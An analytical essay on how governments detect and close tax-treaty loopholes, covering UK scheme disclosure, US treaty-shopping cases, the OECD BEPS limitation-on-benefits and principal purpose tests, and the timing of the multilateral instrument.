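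Devereux and colleagues collected figures on how often disclosure led to a change in the law.

| Year | Schemes newly disclosed (income, property and payroll taxes) | Disclosed schemes hit by a change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 607 | 224 |
| 2006–07 | 346 | 177 |
| 2007–08 | 277 | 104 |
| 2008–09 | 130 | 40 |
| 2009–10 | 177 | 15 |
| 2010–11 | 118 | 9 |

The two columns cover slightly different twelve-month periods, so they are only roughly comparable. Over the six years, the law changed for 569 disclosed schemes, and HMRC said that disclosure had informed 60 measures in Finance Acts. Each measure may therefore have dealt with nine or ten schemes on average. This is encouraging because it suggests that legislators don't need a separate measure for every scheme.

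The fall in disclosures is harder to interpret. Promoters may have given up because the government closed their schemes too quickly to make money, which was one purpose of the rules, or they may have stopped reporting their schemes. By the end of 2006 HMRC had found more than 100 businesses that appeared to be promoting reportable schemes without disclosing them. Neidle (2025), in *Criminalising tax avoidance*, says that every scheme his group has investigated should have been disclosed and that none was. His group presumably picks schemes that look suspicious, so this doesn't show how often schemes in general go undisclosed, but it suggests that the least scrupulous promoters ignore the rules. Since 18 March 2026 HMRC has been able to fine them itself instead of having to apply to the courts (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties*, 2026).

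### Schemes without an adviser

Mandatory reporting of avoidance schemes is also declining outside Britain, according to new Tax Justice Network data in Michel (2026), *Indicator deep dive*. The network, a campaign group that ranks countries by how much corporate tax abuse their laws allow, warns that AI is creating new difficulties for tax transparency.

The rules were written for a market in which advisers sell schemes to clients. If a company asks an AI system to design a scheme for its own use, there may be no promoter. The company can still have a duty to report, since American taxpayers report separately and British users must report when nobody else does. But without a promoter there is no secrecy clause or fee tied to the tax saved, so the general hallmarks are unlikely to apply. That leaves the specific hallmarks, which cover a mechanism only if somebody thought of it in advance.

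Supervision would be harder too. In 2008 HMRC was receiving disclosures from about 450 promoters and knew of some 12,500 users of disclosed schemes. One promoter could report a scheme along with a list of its clients. A company that works alone reports only its own scheme, and it has an incentive to decide that the scheme isn't reportable.

### Going to court

Once a government knows that people are abusing a treaty, it can challenge them in court without changing the treaty's text. The United States did this in *Aiken*, which the Tax Court decided in its favor in 1971, but over the next 25 years it found that it had won little.

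In 1984 the IRS tried to extend the ruling to conduits that kept a margin. It considered a Swiss group whose Antilles subsidiary borrowed from its parent at 10% and lent to an American sister company at 11%. The IRS decided the subsidiary was a mere conduit without real control over the interest, so the treaty exemption did not apply. It reached the same conclusion for an Antilles company that had sold bonds to the public. Tax specialists accused the IRS of settling a treaty question unilaterally. Rosenthal thought the IRS was right about the Swiss loan but wrong about the public bonds.

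The courts gave the IRS little help. In *SDI Netherlands* (1996), a Bermudian company licensed rights to a Dutch affiliate, which licensed them to an American one. Royalties paid directly from the American company to Bermuda would have been taxed at 30%. The Tax Court refused to treat the Dutch company as a sham, partly because it kept a small taxable margin. A year later the Seventh Circuit upheld the exemption for the American utility that had borrowed from outside lenders through the Antilles. Marian calls *Aiken* a Pyrrhic victory, because taxpayers could learn from the judgment how to avoid its result.

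India's government opposed a challenge to a loophole in its 1982 tax treaty with Mauritius. Under the treaty, only Mauritius could tax a Mauritian company's gains from selling Indian shares, and it did not tax them. Foreign investors therefore set up companies there. In 2000 the Indian tax administration told its officers to accept a Mauritian certificate of residence as sufficient proof that a company was resident there. Campaigners contested this instruction, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Union of India v. Azadi Bachao Andolan* (2003), reasoning that a developing country might tolerate treaty shopping to attract investment.

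The two governments finally amended the treaty through a protocol signed in May 2016. It let India tax gains on shares bought from 1 April 2017, at half the normal rate for the first two years. The old treaty rules still applied to gains on shares bought earlier, and litigation over those gains continued. Thirteen and a half years passed between the judgment and the first purchases covered by the new rule, but for much of that time India was not trying very hard to close the loophole.

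### Renegotiating with each partner

The United States responded to *Aiken* by adding limitation on benefits (LOB) articles to its treaties. These require a company to show a sufficient connection to the partner country, for example through its owners or its business there. Keeping a small margin, such as one percentage point of interest, defeated the courts but does not give a shell company that connection. *The U.S.-Netherlands Income Tax Treaty*, a commentary on a later treaty with the Dutch, argues that the treaty's detailed LOB article severely limits outsiders' use of Dutch holding companies while protecting genuine Dutch residents.

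But every partner has to agree, and the old treaty stays in force during the talks. In November 1995, 24 years after *Aiken*, the United States ended its treaty with Malta because, it said, the treaty had no LOB article.

Negotiators can also prepare for abuse before it happens. The American treaty with Luxembourg covers American companies with a Luxembourg branch. The United States gives up its tax on the branch's profits because it expects Luxembourg to tax them, but the branch might reduce those profits to zero with deductible payments to a third country. If tax on the branch falls below a set minimum, the treaty benefits end automatically. In 2016 the United States put a broader version into its model treaty, so that some benefits end if the partner later introduces a special low-tax regime. Clauses like these avoid a second negotiation, but only for problems the negotiators foresaw.

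### Overriding treaties by statute

Congress can change the effect of every American tax treaty with a single statute. Marian's main example is the branch profits tax of 1986. A foreign company with an American subsidiary faced one tax on the subsidiary's profits and another on the dividends the subsidiary sent home. By his account, foreign owners began to use limited liability companies instead in the 1980s. These protected the owner from the business's debts just as a subsidiary would, but the tax system treated the business as a branch, meaning a part of its foreign owner. Money a branch sent home was not a dividend, so the second tax did not apply.

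Congress imposed a 30% tax on profits that leave such a branch, to replace the missing dividend tax. Some US treaties explicitly ruled out a second tax of this kind, so the new law conflicted with them. The United States then renegotiated its treaties to include the tax.

Reversing the usual order let the government stop the practice without waiting for its partners. The government also drew criticism for breaking its word. Marian thinks the political damage was tolerable, because other governments often face the same abuse and may welcome the fix. That is plausible for a tax on branches, which most governments could also want to collect, but much less plausible for an override that took revenue away from the partner. A legislature cannot override a treaty this way if its country's constitution ranks treaties above ordinary statutes.

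### Ending the treaty

Either side can end a tax treaty by giving notice, without the other's consent, and the termination can take effect within months. The American cases show that governments can still take a long time to use this option.

In 1979 the US Treasury announced that it would renegotiate the treaty covering the British Virgin Islands. The two sides agreed on a new text in 1981, but that September the Treasury asked the Senate to put it on hold because it still left too much room for abuse. New talks broke down over a clause against treaty shopping. Notice of termination followed on 30 June 1982, and the treaty ended six months later.

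In 1983 the Treasury ended the treaties with more than a dozen other territories without negotiating first. It explained to Congress that if a treaty stays in force during talks, the partner will underestimate how serious the United States is and drag the talks out. There was also little real investment to protect.

The US Treasury negotiated with the Netherlands Antilles for about eight years before giving up in 1987. According to Crandall's *The Termination of the United States-Netherlands Antilles Tax Treaty* (1988), the Treasury wanted strict conditions on who could use the treaty, while the islands wanted to keep some of their business as a tax haven. The two governments signed a replacement treaty in August 1986, but it had not entered into force when the Treasury gave notice on 29 June 1987 that the existing treaty would end on 1 January 1988.

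Ending the Antilles treaty caused trouble in the bond market. The 1984 exemption for interest paid to foreign portfolio lenders covered only new debt. Older bonds that companies had issued through the Antilles still depended on the treaty, and without it the 30% tax would have applied to their interest. Within weeks the Treasury backed down and kept the treaty's article on interest, which had made the islands famous, in force after the rest of the treaty ended.

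| Case | Start of the clock | Legal effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Virgin Islands, termination | Treasury announces talks, 1979 | 1 January 1983 | 3 to 4 years |
| Other territories, termination | Treasury announces the end, 1983 | 1 January 1984 | up to a year |
| Netherlands Antilles, termination | Talks begin, about 1979 | 1 January 1988, except for interest | 8 to 9 years |
| India and Mauritius, renegotiation | Supreme Court judgment, October 2003 | 1 April 2017, new shares only | 13½ years |

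All of these measurements start well after investors had begun to use the route, or at least after officials had begun to worry about it, so they understate the full time taken to close the loophole. The notice period was only about six months in the two cases with exact dates, and nearly all the delay came from deciding to give notice.

### Marian's matrix

Governments usually describe these options as steps of increasing severity, with termination as the last. The OECD calls termination a last resort, and the US Treasury has called it a nuclear weapon. Marian rejects this ordering and argues that the right response depends on how many treaties people are abusing, and on whether they exploit one provision or the treaty as a whole.

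| | Most or all treaties | One or a few treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty as a whole | Renegotiate them all (LOB articles) | Terminate (Netherlands Antilles) |
| One provision | Override by statute (branch profits tax) | Renegotiate the provision or add a switch-off clause (Canada, 2007) |

When treaty shoppers can use almost any treaty, terminating a few does not help, and terminating all of them would harm a great deal of honest business. An override suits a single faulty provision that appears everywhere, because one statute can correct it in every treaty. It is too blunt for a fault in one treaty, which the two governments can correct themselves. Termination suits a treaty that serves mainly as a tool for avoidance, because there is little left to save and negotiating first only prolongs the abuse. The notice of termination also warns other partners.

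He separately asks who is responsible for the abuse. If taxpayers are using a treaty in a way that neither government wants, the two governments have similar interests and a good chance of agreeing. If the partner government encourages the abuse, the response should target that government, usually by terminating the treaty.

The American record supports Marian on the order of events, since Congress overrode treaties before renegotiating them and the Treasury ended a dozen treaties without any talks. It supports him less on the harm caused by termination. He expects termination to harm few innocent people when a treaty has little legitimate use, but large American companies had come to use the Antilles treaty in their ordinary borrowing. By 1987 the abuse was difficult to separate from the ordinary business, and the Treasury had to rescue the bondholders. This is a reason to terminate early,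 and the Treasury reasoned the same way about the smaller territories, whose treaties were easy to end because few people had started to rely on them.

His cases also all come from the United States, which has an unusually large market. It could do without a treaty with Malta for 15 years, until a new one entered into force in 2010. A poorer country that ends a treaty with its main source of investment takes a bigger risk.

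For cases in which the partner state itself is responsible, a United Nations subcommittee proposed a more cautious order in *Treaty Abuse and Treaty Shopping* (2006). The injured state should first ask for an explanation, then use the treaty's dispute procedure, and take unilateral measures only if both fail. These steps are meant to respect the duty to perform treaties in good faith, but they also give a partner that profits from delay two more chances to delay. A state can avoid this problem by terminating the treaty under its exit clause, which requires proper notice but no proof that anybody broke the rules.

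### Why the traffic moved, and who gained from delay

Setting up a new route took two days in *Aiken*, while closing an old one, the treaty with the British Virgin Islands, took more than three years. Officials later told Congress that third-country investors' use of the other territories' treaties was growing but not yet widespread when the Treasury ended them. This suggests a likely shift to those treaties but doesn't measure one, since the Treasury acted before such use could build up.

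Uchiyama counted many possible stopovers, so a country that closes its own route mostly loses business to the others. That gives it a good argument for refusing to go first.

The Antilles had a lot of revenue to lose. They taxed the finance companies lightly, but the volume of business was so large that it brought in between 25% and 30% of the islands' tax revenue, and they kept that income for as long as the talks lasted. A partner can also create the opportunity by changing its own law. The UN subcommittee gives the example of a state that exempts certain companies from tax and therefore cannot present them as residents under its treaties. The state introduces a 1% tax on these companies, which they can set off against their annual registration fee. They then qualify as residents without paying anything extra.

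The country losing tax revenue may also have reasons to wait. American officials at first accepted borrowing through the Antilles because it let American companies borrow more cheaply. One estimate put the revenue lost through the islands at $700 million to $1 billion, but much of that could not have been recovered for long because of the 1984 exemption, which Congress granted partly so that foreigners would lend to the US government at lower rates. The Indian government also defended the Mauritius route in court while investment was coming in through it.

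Delay also hurt countries outside these arrangements. UN experts noted in 2003 that many developing countries found it hard to get treaties with certain developed countries, because the main investors there could already use another country's treaty. The experts had discussed treaty abuse in 1983 and again in 1987, when they identified its main types and considered possible treaty articles against it. The 2001 update of the UN's model treaty included none of that work. In October 2006 the subcommittee was still asking members for written comments on a draft.

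## Agreeing on a common fix in the BEPS project

### Decades of optional advice

The OECD's tax committee took up treaty shopping in 1977, six years after the judgment in *Aiken*. It added the term "beneficial owner" to its model treaty, so that an agent or nominee who collects income for somebody else could not claim the reduced rates. It was much less clear whether the term excluded a conduit company, which holds its loan in its own right and owes a separate debt to its owner. The committee also added two examples of treaty shopping to the commentary, its official notes on the model, and promised an in-depth study.

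The OECD's 2015 report on treaty abuse describes what followed. The study appeared in 1986 as two reports, one of them on conduit companies. In 1992 the committee added sample clauses against conduits to the commentary. In 2003 it added a full limitation on benefits (LOB) article, based on the 1996 American model treaty, and a clause on the purpose of a transaction, based on British practice. It also tried to clarify when a conduit counts as a beneficial owner. By 2014 it had concluded that the beneficial owner concept covers recipients who are obliged to pass the income on, but not other kinds of treaty shopping.

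None of this changed any treaty in force, because governments have to negotiate the model's wording into their treaties one at a time. The clauses in the commentary were also optional, and a country that earned money from conduits had little reason to accept them. By 2003 the OECD had usable wording for both main approaches, but governments had not promised to use either. According to Marian, governments had historically regarded treaty abuse as a domestic matter, and the BEPS project was their first coordinated attempt to deal with it.

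### How the project got its mandate

The G20 leaders met in Los Cabos, Mexico, in June 2012. Near the end of a paragraph on tax, their declaration mentions the need to prevent base erosion and profit shifting and promises to follow the OECD's work "with attention". The leaders were supporting work already under way, and they set no task or date. The finance ministers then asked for a plan, which the OECD published on 19 July 2013. The ministers endorsed it in Moscow the next day (Bhogal 2013, *The G20 leaders' declaration*), and the leaders endorsed it in St Petersburg in September.

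Money and publicity explain the timing of governments' action better than the OECD's capacity does, because the OECD already had its tax committee, its staff and much of the wording. After the financial crisis, many governments were cutting spending and looking for revenue, and the OECD's *Explanatory Statement* (2014) gives severe fiscal consolidation as the project's background. Newspapers were also reporting how little tax some multinationals paid. In a report to the finance ministers, the OECD (2013) wrote that political pressure and public outcry had risen since the Los Cabos summit to levels not seen since 2008. It mentioned leaked files on offshore accounts and the very low tax rates that multinationals could achieve legally.

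The OECD's *Action Plan on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting* (2013) warned that without a deal, countries might act alone to protect their revenue, leading to "global tax chaos" and widespread double taxation. That risk probably also made a common fix more attractive even to governments that benefited from the existing gaps.

The plan contained 15 actions with deadlines between September 2014 and December 2015. Action 6, on treaty abuse, had one of the earliest. The tax committee's working groups were used to reaching consensus on routine matters, so the plan required them to change their methods. It suggested small focus groups, each led by one country, which would prepare drafts remotely between meetings. Over its full course, the project also received more than 1,400 submissions from outsiders and held 14 public consultations.

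The OECD published an interim report on Action 6 on schedule in September 2014, reflecting a consensus governments had reached by July. The final report came out on 5 October 2015, along with the reports on the other actions. G20 leaders endorsed the package that November, according to the OECD's *Explanatory Statement to the Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures*.

One project cannot show which of these causes mattered most. But the deadline came from political leaders, who were responding to public anger about well-known companies. A loophole in an obscure agreement, found by an AI system and used quietly, would probably not attract the same attention.

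### A detailed rule and a general standard

Action 6 had to settle how a treaty should distinguish a conduit from a real business. The LOB article does this by listing who qualifies. Individuals, governments, and certain charities and pension funds qualify automatically. Under the 2015 draft, a company has to pass at least one of these tests:

- **Stock exchange.** Its shares trade regularly on a recognised exchange, and either most of the trading or the company's management is in its home country. Subsidiaries of such companies can also qualify.
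- **Ownership and base erosion.** Qualifying residents of its home country own at least half of each class of its shares on at least half the days of the tax year. It must also pay less than half its gross income to outsiders in tax-deductible form.
- **Active business.** It runs a real business at home and the income is connected with that business. Managing its own investments does not count.
- **Equivalent benefits.** Enough of it belongs to foreigners who would have received an equally good rate under their own treaties. This test is optional.
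- **Discretion.** The tax authority makes an exception because the company was not set up mainly for treaty benefits.

The principal purpose test (PPT), a single sentence, lets a government refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the facts, that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The taxpayer can still keep the benefit by establishing that it fits the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions. Saving tax need not be the main purpose, and the government does not need conclusive proof of intent. But under the commentary, officials should not lightly assume such a purpose, and an arrangement's effects alone will not usually be enough to show it.

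### Both tests on one conduit

The company in country B from the earlier example receives 1,000,000 in interest from A and pays 990,000 to its owner in C. It fails the LOB tests because its owner lives in C, 99% of its gross income leaves as deductible interest, and it only holds an investment. The owner cannot rely on equivalent benefits because A and C have no treaty. An official in A can establish all this from the share register and the accounts, and A collects its 300,000.

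The principal purpose test (PPT) leads to the same result, but the official has to ask why the loan is in B. The OECD's commentary includes an example that closely resembles *Aiken*. A company moves a 4% loan to a subsidiary in a treaty country in exchange for three notes that pay 3.9%, and the tax on the interest falls from 25% to zero. If the facts show that the treaty was one of the principal reasons for the transfer, the subsidiary loses the exemption, even though it keeps a small margin, which had worked in the American courts.

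The owner in C might now try to get around the LOB article by asking a bank listed and managed in B to hold the loan and pass on the interest for a fee. The bank passes the stock exchange test, so A has to give it the zero rate. The OECD recognised this weakness, and its commentary uses a similar arrangement with a listed bank to show that the PPT can deny a benefit to a company that passes the LOB tests.

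A second way to pass the ownership and base erosion test is to adjust shareholdings and payments to meet its thresholds. Suppose individuals living in B hold half the company's shares from January until early July, when the owner buys them back. The company pays 490,000 in interest to C, just under half its gross income. B taxes the remaining 510,000 at 20%, or 102,000. In December the company pays the last 408,000 to the owner as a dividend, which B is assumed not to tax. The owner ends up with 898,000, minus whatever the temporary shareholders charge, compared with 700,000 if A's company had paid the owner directly. A court might hold that the temporary shareholders never really owned their shares, but the scheme fits the wording of the test.

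Under the PPT, adjusting the numbers achieves nothing, and the repurchase in July would be difficult to explain.

| Company in B | Under the LOB | Under the PPT |
|---|---|---|
| Shell owned from C | 30% tax | 30% tax |
| Listed bank passing on interest | Zero rate | 30% tax |
| Shell with temporary local shareholders | Zero rate on the wording | Probably 30% tax |
| Staffed regional office of a foreign group | Depends mainly on the active business test | Probably zero rate |

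The last row resembles another example in the commentary, in which a group compares several countries and chooses one because of its workforce, courts, political stability and tax treaties. The PPT does not apply if the office there does real work with its own staff, assets and risks. Under the LOB, the same office would fail the ownership test because its parent is foreign, so its interest income would qualify only if it were connected with an active business in B.

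### What rules and standards cost

Lawyers call a detailed provision such as the LOB a rule and a general one such as the PPT a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to use, because taxpayers have to predict a future decision and a court or official has to make it.

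In a simple version of this argument, a rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds

(extra cost of writing the rule) ÷ (extra cost per case under the standard).

Suppose a limitation-on-benefits (LOB) article costs two governments 2 million more to negotiate than a principal purpose test (PPT), but each case under the PPT costs 50,000 more in legal advice and litigation. The LOB is then cheaper overall if there are more than 40 cases. A detailed rule like the LOB could easily be worth negotiating for a treaty that thousands of companies use, but might not be for one that few use.

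Action 6 supports the first half of the argument. The LOB and its commentary fill about 34 pages of the final report, while the PPT takes up about 15, nearly all of them explanation and examples. The LOB and its commentary were also unfinished. In May 2015 the OECD was still working on the wording in a discussion draft, *BEPS Action 6* (2015). At the end of that month the United States published a new version of its own LOB for comment, and the other governments agreed to wait for the result. The final report therefore printed the LOB as a draft, to be completed in 2016.

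The length of that explanation also suggests that the rule creates uncertainty for honest taxpayers. In one example, a company compares three similar countries for a new factory and chooses the only one that has a tax treaty with its home country. It keeps the treaty benefits because its main reasons are expansion and lower costs. An investor that raises its stake from 24% to 25% primarily to get a lower tax rate on dividends also keeps the benefits, because the treaty itself sets the threshold at 25%. A shareholder who sells a bank the right to a dividend that has been declared but not yet paid would normally lose the lower rate. These answers are sensible, but a taxpayer could hardly have predicted all of them from the PPT's one sentence. Courts in different countries may also disagree about cases that the examples do not cover.

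The contrast between the LOB and the PPT is less sharp in practice. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Some of the LOB's content is decided only when officials apply it, because they have to judge whether a business is "substantial" and whether to make an exception. The examples settle some of the PPT's content in advance.

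The simple calculation also leaves out people who search for gaps. A program could test thousands of ownership structures against the LOB's thresholds and immediately find which ones pass. It couldn't score them against the PPT in the same way, because the result depends on how an official or judge will later interpret the taxpayer's reasons. A company's request to an AI system for the cheapest route might even become evidence of its purpose. But AI could also help the company by suggesting a plausible business reason for every step. The commentary says that merely asserting such a reason is not enough, but testing it takes skilled auditors. The OECD acknowledges that some administrations may lack the capacity to apply even the detailed rules.

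If variants of a scheme become easy to find, a standard such as the principal purpose test (PPT) has an important advantage because governments do not need to negotiate new wording for each one. They still have to notice the scheme and may have to win in court. Much of the delay therefore moves from negotiation to detection and litigation, where it may be shorter but is harder to measure.

### Few commitments and many choices

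The OECD's *Explanatory Statement* (2015) describes the project's aim as a single set of consensus-based international tax rules, but the governments committed to much less. The accounting firm EY (2015) lists the parts of the final package by how binding they are.

| Status | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Harmful tax practices; treaty abuse; country-by-country reports by multinationals; dispute resolution |
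| Revised international standards | Pricing within corporate groups; when a foreign company has a taxable presence |
| Common approaches and best practices | Mismatches between countries' classifications; low-taxed foreign subsidiaries; interest deductions; disclosure of tax schemes |
| Analytical reports | The digital economy; data on profit shifting; a multilateral instrument |

Governments chose minimum standards particularly where inaction by some countries would harm others, for example by making them less competitive. Treaty shopping is such a case, because taxpayers move to whichever routes stay open. Governments did not make disclosure of tax schemes a minimum standard, although some of them discover loopholes through it.

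Even the minimum standard on treaty abuse left countries a choice. Every treaty should state that the two countries do not intend to create opportunities for tax avoidance, including through treaty shopping. The countries can then adopt a principal purpose test (PPT) alone, a PPT together with a limitation-on-benefits (LOB) rule, or a detailed LOB rule with a separate mechanism against conduit financing. The OECD justified this flexibility partly on the grounds that some countries had constitutional or EU law concerns about the exact wording, while others already had strong domestic rules or court doctrines against abuse.

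The commitment also requires a country to act only if another committed country asks it to. A country that is not worried about treaty shopping at its own expense can leave its partner to apply the new provisions. The commitment covers existing treaties, but the report states that no country has promised to amend them within a specified period. The OECD expected the multilateral instrument to speed up the amendments, but joining it was voluntary.

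These concessions make the two-year negotiation less impressive. The governments agreed on what an adequate treaty must contain, but put off choosing a version for each treaty and setting a date. They probably had to do this to reach an agreement by 2015, because a single compulsory text would have forced some countries to abandon either the LOB or the PPT.

### Countries that joined late

The negotiators were mainly OECD and G20 members. G20 countries outside the OECD, such as India, China and Brazil, took part as Associates on an equal footing. Under the 2013 plan, other countries could contribute only by ad hoc invitation or through existing OECD bodies, such as the Task Force on Tax and Development and the global forums on tax. An inclusive framework, open to all interested countries on equal terms, was to follow in 2016, after the minimum standards had been set.

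The objection is that most developing countries were invited to carry out and monitor choices they had not made. The agenda was also narrow. The plan acknowledged that some governments were unhappy with how existing standards divide taxing rights between source and residence countries, but did not aim to change that division. Many developing countries are mainly source countries for foreign investment, so the division may have mattered more to them than the wording of a limitation-on-benefits rule. When the plan came out, campaigners called for a stronger UN tax committee (Tax Journal, *BEPS is a critical issue for 'all parties', says OECD*, 2013).

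The OECD replied in its final reports that it had involved developing countries extensively and that some had taken part directly in its tax committee. It also cited contributions from African, Latin American and French-speaking tax organisations, the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

This answers the charge that nobody consulted developing countries, but consultation gives them less influence than an equal role in setting the agenda. The objection applies much less to India or Brazil than to smaller countries outside the G20. A smaller group can probably agree faster, but the countries left out may feel less obliged to adopt the result, which matters when the fix has to be applied to treaties around the world.

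### How long each stage took

| Stage | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use to official notice | *Aiken* loan transfer, March 1964 | OECD commentary, 1977 | About 13 years |
| Notice to political mandate | OECD commentary, 1977 | Finance ministers endorse the plan, July 2013 | About 36 years |
| Mandate to agreed text | July 2013 | Final report, October 2015 | 2 years and 2½ months |

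The length of each stage depends on which events mark its start and end. The count here starts in 1977, when the OECD's members first addressed conduits together, although American officials knew about them earlier. Treating the Los Cabos declaration as the mandate would shorten the second stage by about a year and lengthen the third to three years and three months. Treating the consensus of July 2014 as the agreed text would cut the third stage to about one year. With any of these choices, governments took roughly ten times as long or more to reach a mandate as they then took to agree on the text.

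The drafting, however, began before 2013. Both the LOB and a purpose-based clause had been in the commentary since 2003, and some countries had already used such provisions in their treaties. The negotiators mostly had to adapt and combine them. A new kind of loophole, with no tested wording to copy, could take much longer to fix even with the same political pressure. Without that pressure, the committee had earlier taken 15 years, from 1977 to 1992, to get from its first examples of treaty shopping to a set of optional clauses against conduits.

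## Changing many treaties at once with the multilateral instrument

### Thousands of separate negotiations

Governments agreed on rules against treaty abuse in October 2015, but they still had to put them into more than 3,000 bilateral treaties whose details vary widely. According to Mondaq, a site that carries legal briefings, the OECD had recognised in a 2014 report that each treaty would have to be renegotiated separately. International Tax Review's *Action 15* expected this to take decades.

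A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The 107 countries and territories that have joined the multilateral instrument (MLI) have agreed to change about 2,000 of the treaties between them. Each treaty has two sides, so without the MLI the average member would have had to renegotiate about 37 treaties (2,000 × 2 ÷ 107). The MLI had changed 68 of France's treaties by April 2026, according to RegFollower, a tax news site, so France would have had to renegotiate at least that many.

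| Renegotiations each country completes per year | Average member (37 treaties) | France (68 treaties) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 years | 68 years |
| 2 | 19 years | 34 years |
| 4 | 9 years | 17 years |

These rates are assumptions. Four a year would be ambitious, because each renegotiation needs a willing partner and usually the approval of two legislatures. Treaty shoppers need only one unchanged treaty, so the last treaties on each list would matter as much as the first.

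Kluwer International Tax Blog (2015) argued that the 20 leading countries, with the same political will, could probably amend the treaties among themselves well before a multilateral treaty bound them, and with less legal risk. Twenty countries form 190 pairs, so each country would have 19 treaties to amend and would need to complete nearly five a year to finish within four years. That is conceivable with enough staff and pressure from ministers, but it would have left open the loopholes that run through other countries.

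Some governments still favour renegotiation. During 2026 talks on a United Nations framework convention on tax cooperation, several states supported a duty to renegotiate tax treaties to match the convention, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. Such a duty might make partners more willing to negotiate, but it would not reduce the number of negotiations.

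### From the mandate to the first changed payments

Most of the MLI's dates come from the OECD's *BEPS Multilateral Instrument* (2023), a brochure for governments and companies. The date of the fifth ratification comes from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent Base Erosion*, a government register of signatures and ratifications.

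| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | The OECD's tax committee draws up the mandate for a negotiating group |
| 24 November 2016 | More than 100 countries and territories adopt the text |
| 7 June 2017 | First signing ceremony, in Paris |
| 22 March 2018 | Slovenia deposits the fifth ratification |
| 1 July 2018 | The MLI enters into force |
| 1 January 2019 | The first treaty changes take effect |

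All interested countries could join the negotiating group on an equal footing, unlike in the talks on the BEPS rules themselves. The group finished in 21 months, but it only had to design a legal mechanism for inserting those rules into treaties with different wording, not settle their substance.

Representatives of 76 governments came to the ceremony in Paris, and 68 countries and territories signed that day. According to Tax Justice Network (2017), Pascal Saint-Amans of the OECD told the Financial Times that "treaty shopping will be killed".

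In July 2018 the MLI was in force only for Austria, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Poland and Slovenia, so it could change treaties between at most ten pairs of members. The first changes took effect three years and three months after the OECD published the agreed rules. That was about a year longer than governments had taken to negotiate the rules.

### How two countries' choices combine

The changes the MLI makes vary by treaty. The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent Base Erosion*, which is the text of the MLI, requires each country to first send the OECD a list of the treaties it wants to change. The MLI covers a treaty only if both partners list it and both have the MLI in force. If country A lists its treaty with country B but B does not, the treaty stays unchanged.

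Each country also states which provisions it accepts and which options it chooses. The OECD calls the comparison of the two partners' statements "matching". When the partners disagree, the result depends on the provision, as these examples for the treaty between A and B show.

| Provision | A's position | B's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the treaty is not meant for tax avoidance | Identifies an older sentence for replacement | Does not identify it | The new statement joins the older sentence |
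| Optional sentence on economic cooperation | Wants it | Does not want it | No change |
| Method of relieving double taxation | Chooses one method | Chooses another | Each normally applies its own method to its own residents |
| Rule for companies resident in both countries | Accepts it | Opts out | No change |
| Simplified limitation on benefits (LOB) article | Wants it | Neither wants it nor agrees to it | No LOB article |

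A formal opt-out is called a reservation. In the fourth row, B's reservation keeps the rule out of every treaty that B has listed, whatever its partners want. A country can therefore be a member while accepting little beyond the minimum standards on treaty abuse and dispute resolution.

Countries have less freedom to refuse the minimum standards. They can keep the new statement of purpose out of a treaty only if the treaty already contains similar language. The principal purpose test (PPT), which denies benefits to arrangements made largely to obtain them, applies unless a country uses a permitted exception. In the example, A could refuse the zero rate to the conduit company in B under the test, without negotiating new wording with B.

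A country can change its position completely until it ratifies the MLI. Afterwards it can add treaties and withdraw or narrow its reservations, but it cannot make new reservations, apart from a small exception for newly added treaties. If it leaves the MLI, the changes already made to its treaties remain. These rules make it hard to reopen a loophole by quietly backing out, and they may also make governments more cautious about ratifying.

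### Two starting dates for one treaty

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty it has signed. The MLI enters into force for a country on the first day of the month after three calendar months have passed since the country deposited its ratification with the OECD, so the wait is between three and four months. Even then, the new terms do not apply to taxpayers immediately.

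For withholding taxes, the instrument's changes to a treaty apply to payments from the start of the first calendar year that begins on or after the date the instrument is in force for both countries. For other taxes, such as tax on a company's profits, the changes normally apply to tax years that begin at least six months after that date.

Suppose the MLI enters into force for A on 1 March 2020 and for B on 1 September 2021. Only the second date counts.

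- A must apply the new terms to interest that its companies pay to B from 1 January 2022.
- For taxes on profits, the new terms apply to tax years beginning on or after 1 March 2022. A company whose tax year starts in January is not affected until 1 January 2023.

A conduit company that depends on a low withholding tax would lose its advantage at the earlier date, while a scheme that reduces tax on business profits could keep working for another year under the same treaty.

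Even the formula for withholding taxes caused uncertainty. The MLI entered into force for six countries, including France and Japan, on 1 January 2019, and it was unclear whether the "next calendar year" began that same day or a year later. The formula's words "on or after" suggest the same day. The members approved a formal opinion on the question, the OECD's *Entry into effect under Article 35(1)(a)* (2021), in March 2021, more than two years after the first such case.

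A country can also delay when the MLI's changes take effect for individual treaties. One reservation replaces the date of entry into force with a date 30 days after the OECD receives confirmation that the country has completed its internal procedures for that treaty. This reservation adds a step for each treaty, which is part of what the MLI was supposed to avoid.

### Spain and Argentina

Spain used this reservation, and its treaty with Argentina shows how the delays add up. The Dutch Treaty Database records every date in the table except the last, which follows from the formula.

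| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 June 2017 | Spain and Argentina both sign |
| 28 September 2021 | Spain ratifies |
| 1 January 2022 | The MLI enters into force for Spain |
| 29 September 2025 | Argentina ratifies |
| 1 January 2026 | The MLI enters into force for Argentina |
| 26 May 2026 | Spain confirms its internal procedures for this treaty |
| 1 January 2027 | The new terms apply to withholding taxes |

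The 30 days after Spain's confirmation ended on 25 June 2026, so the new terms apply to payments made from the start of the next calendar year, 1 January 2027. That is nine years and nearly seven months after both governments signed the multilateral instrument. If a company in Argentina pays interest to Spain on 31 December 2026, the old terms still apply.

Spain took more than four years to ratify, but this did not delay the changes to the treaty, because they needed both countries' ratification and Argentina took twice as long. Spain's reservation added the final year of delay. Without the reservation, the new terms would have applied from 1 January 2026, on the natural reading of the formula.

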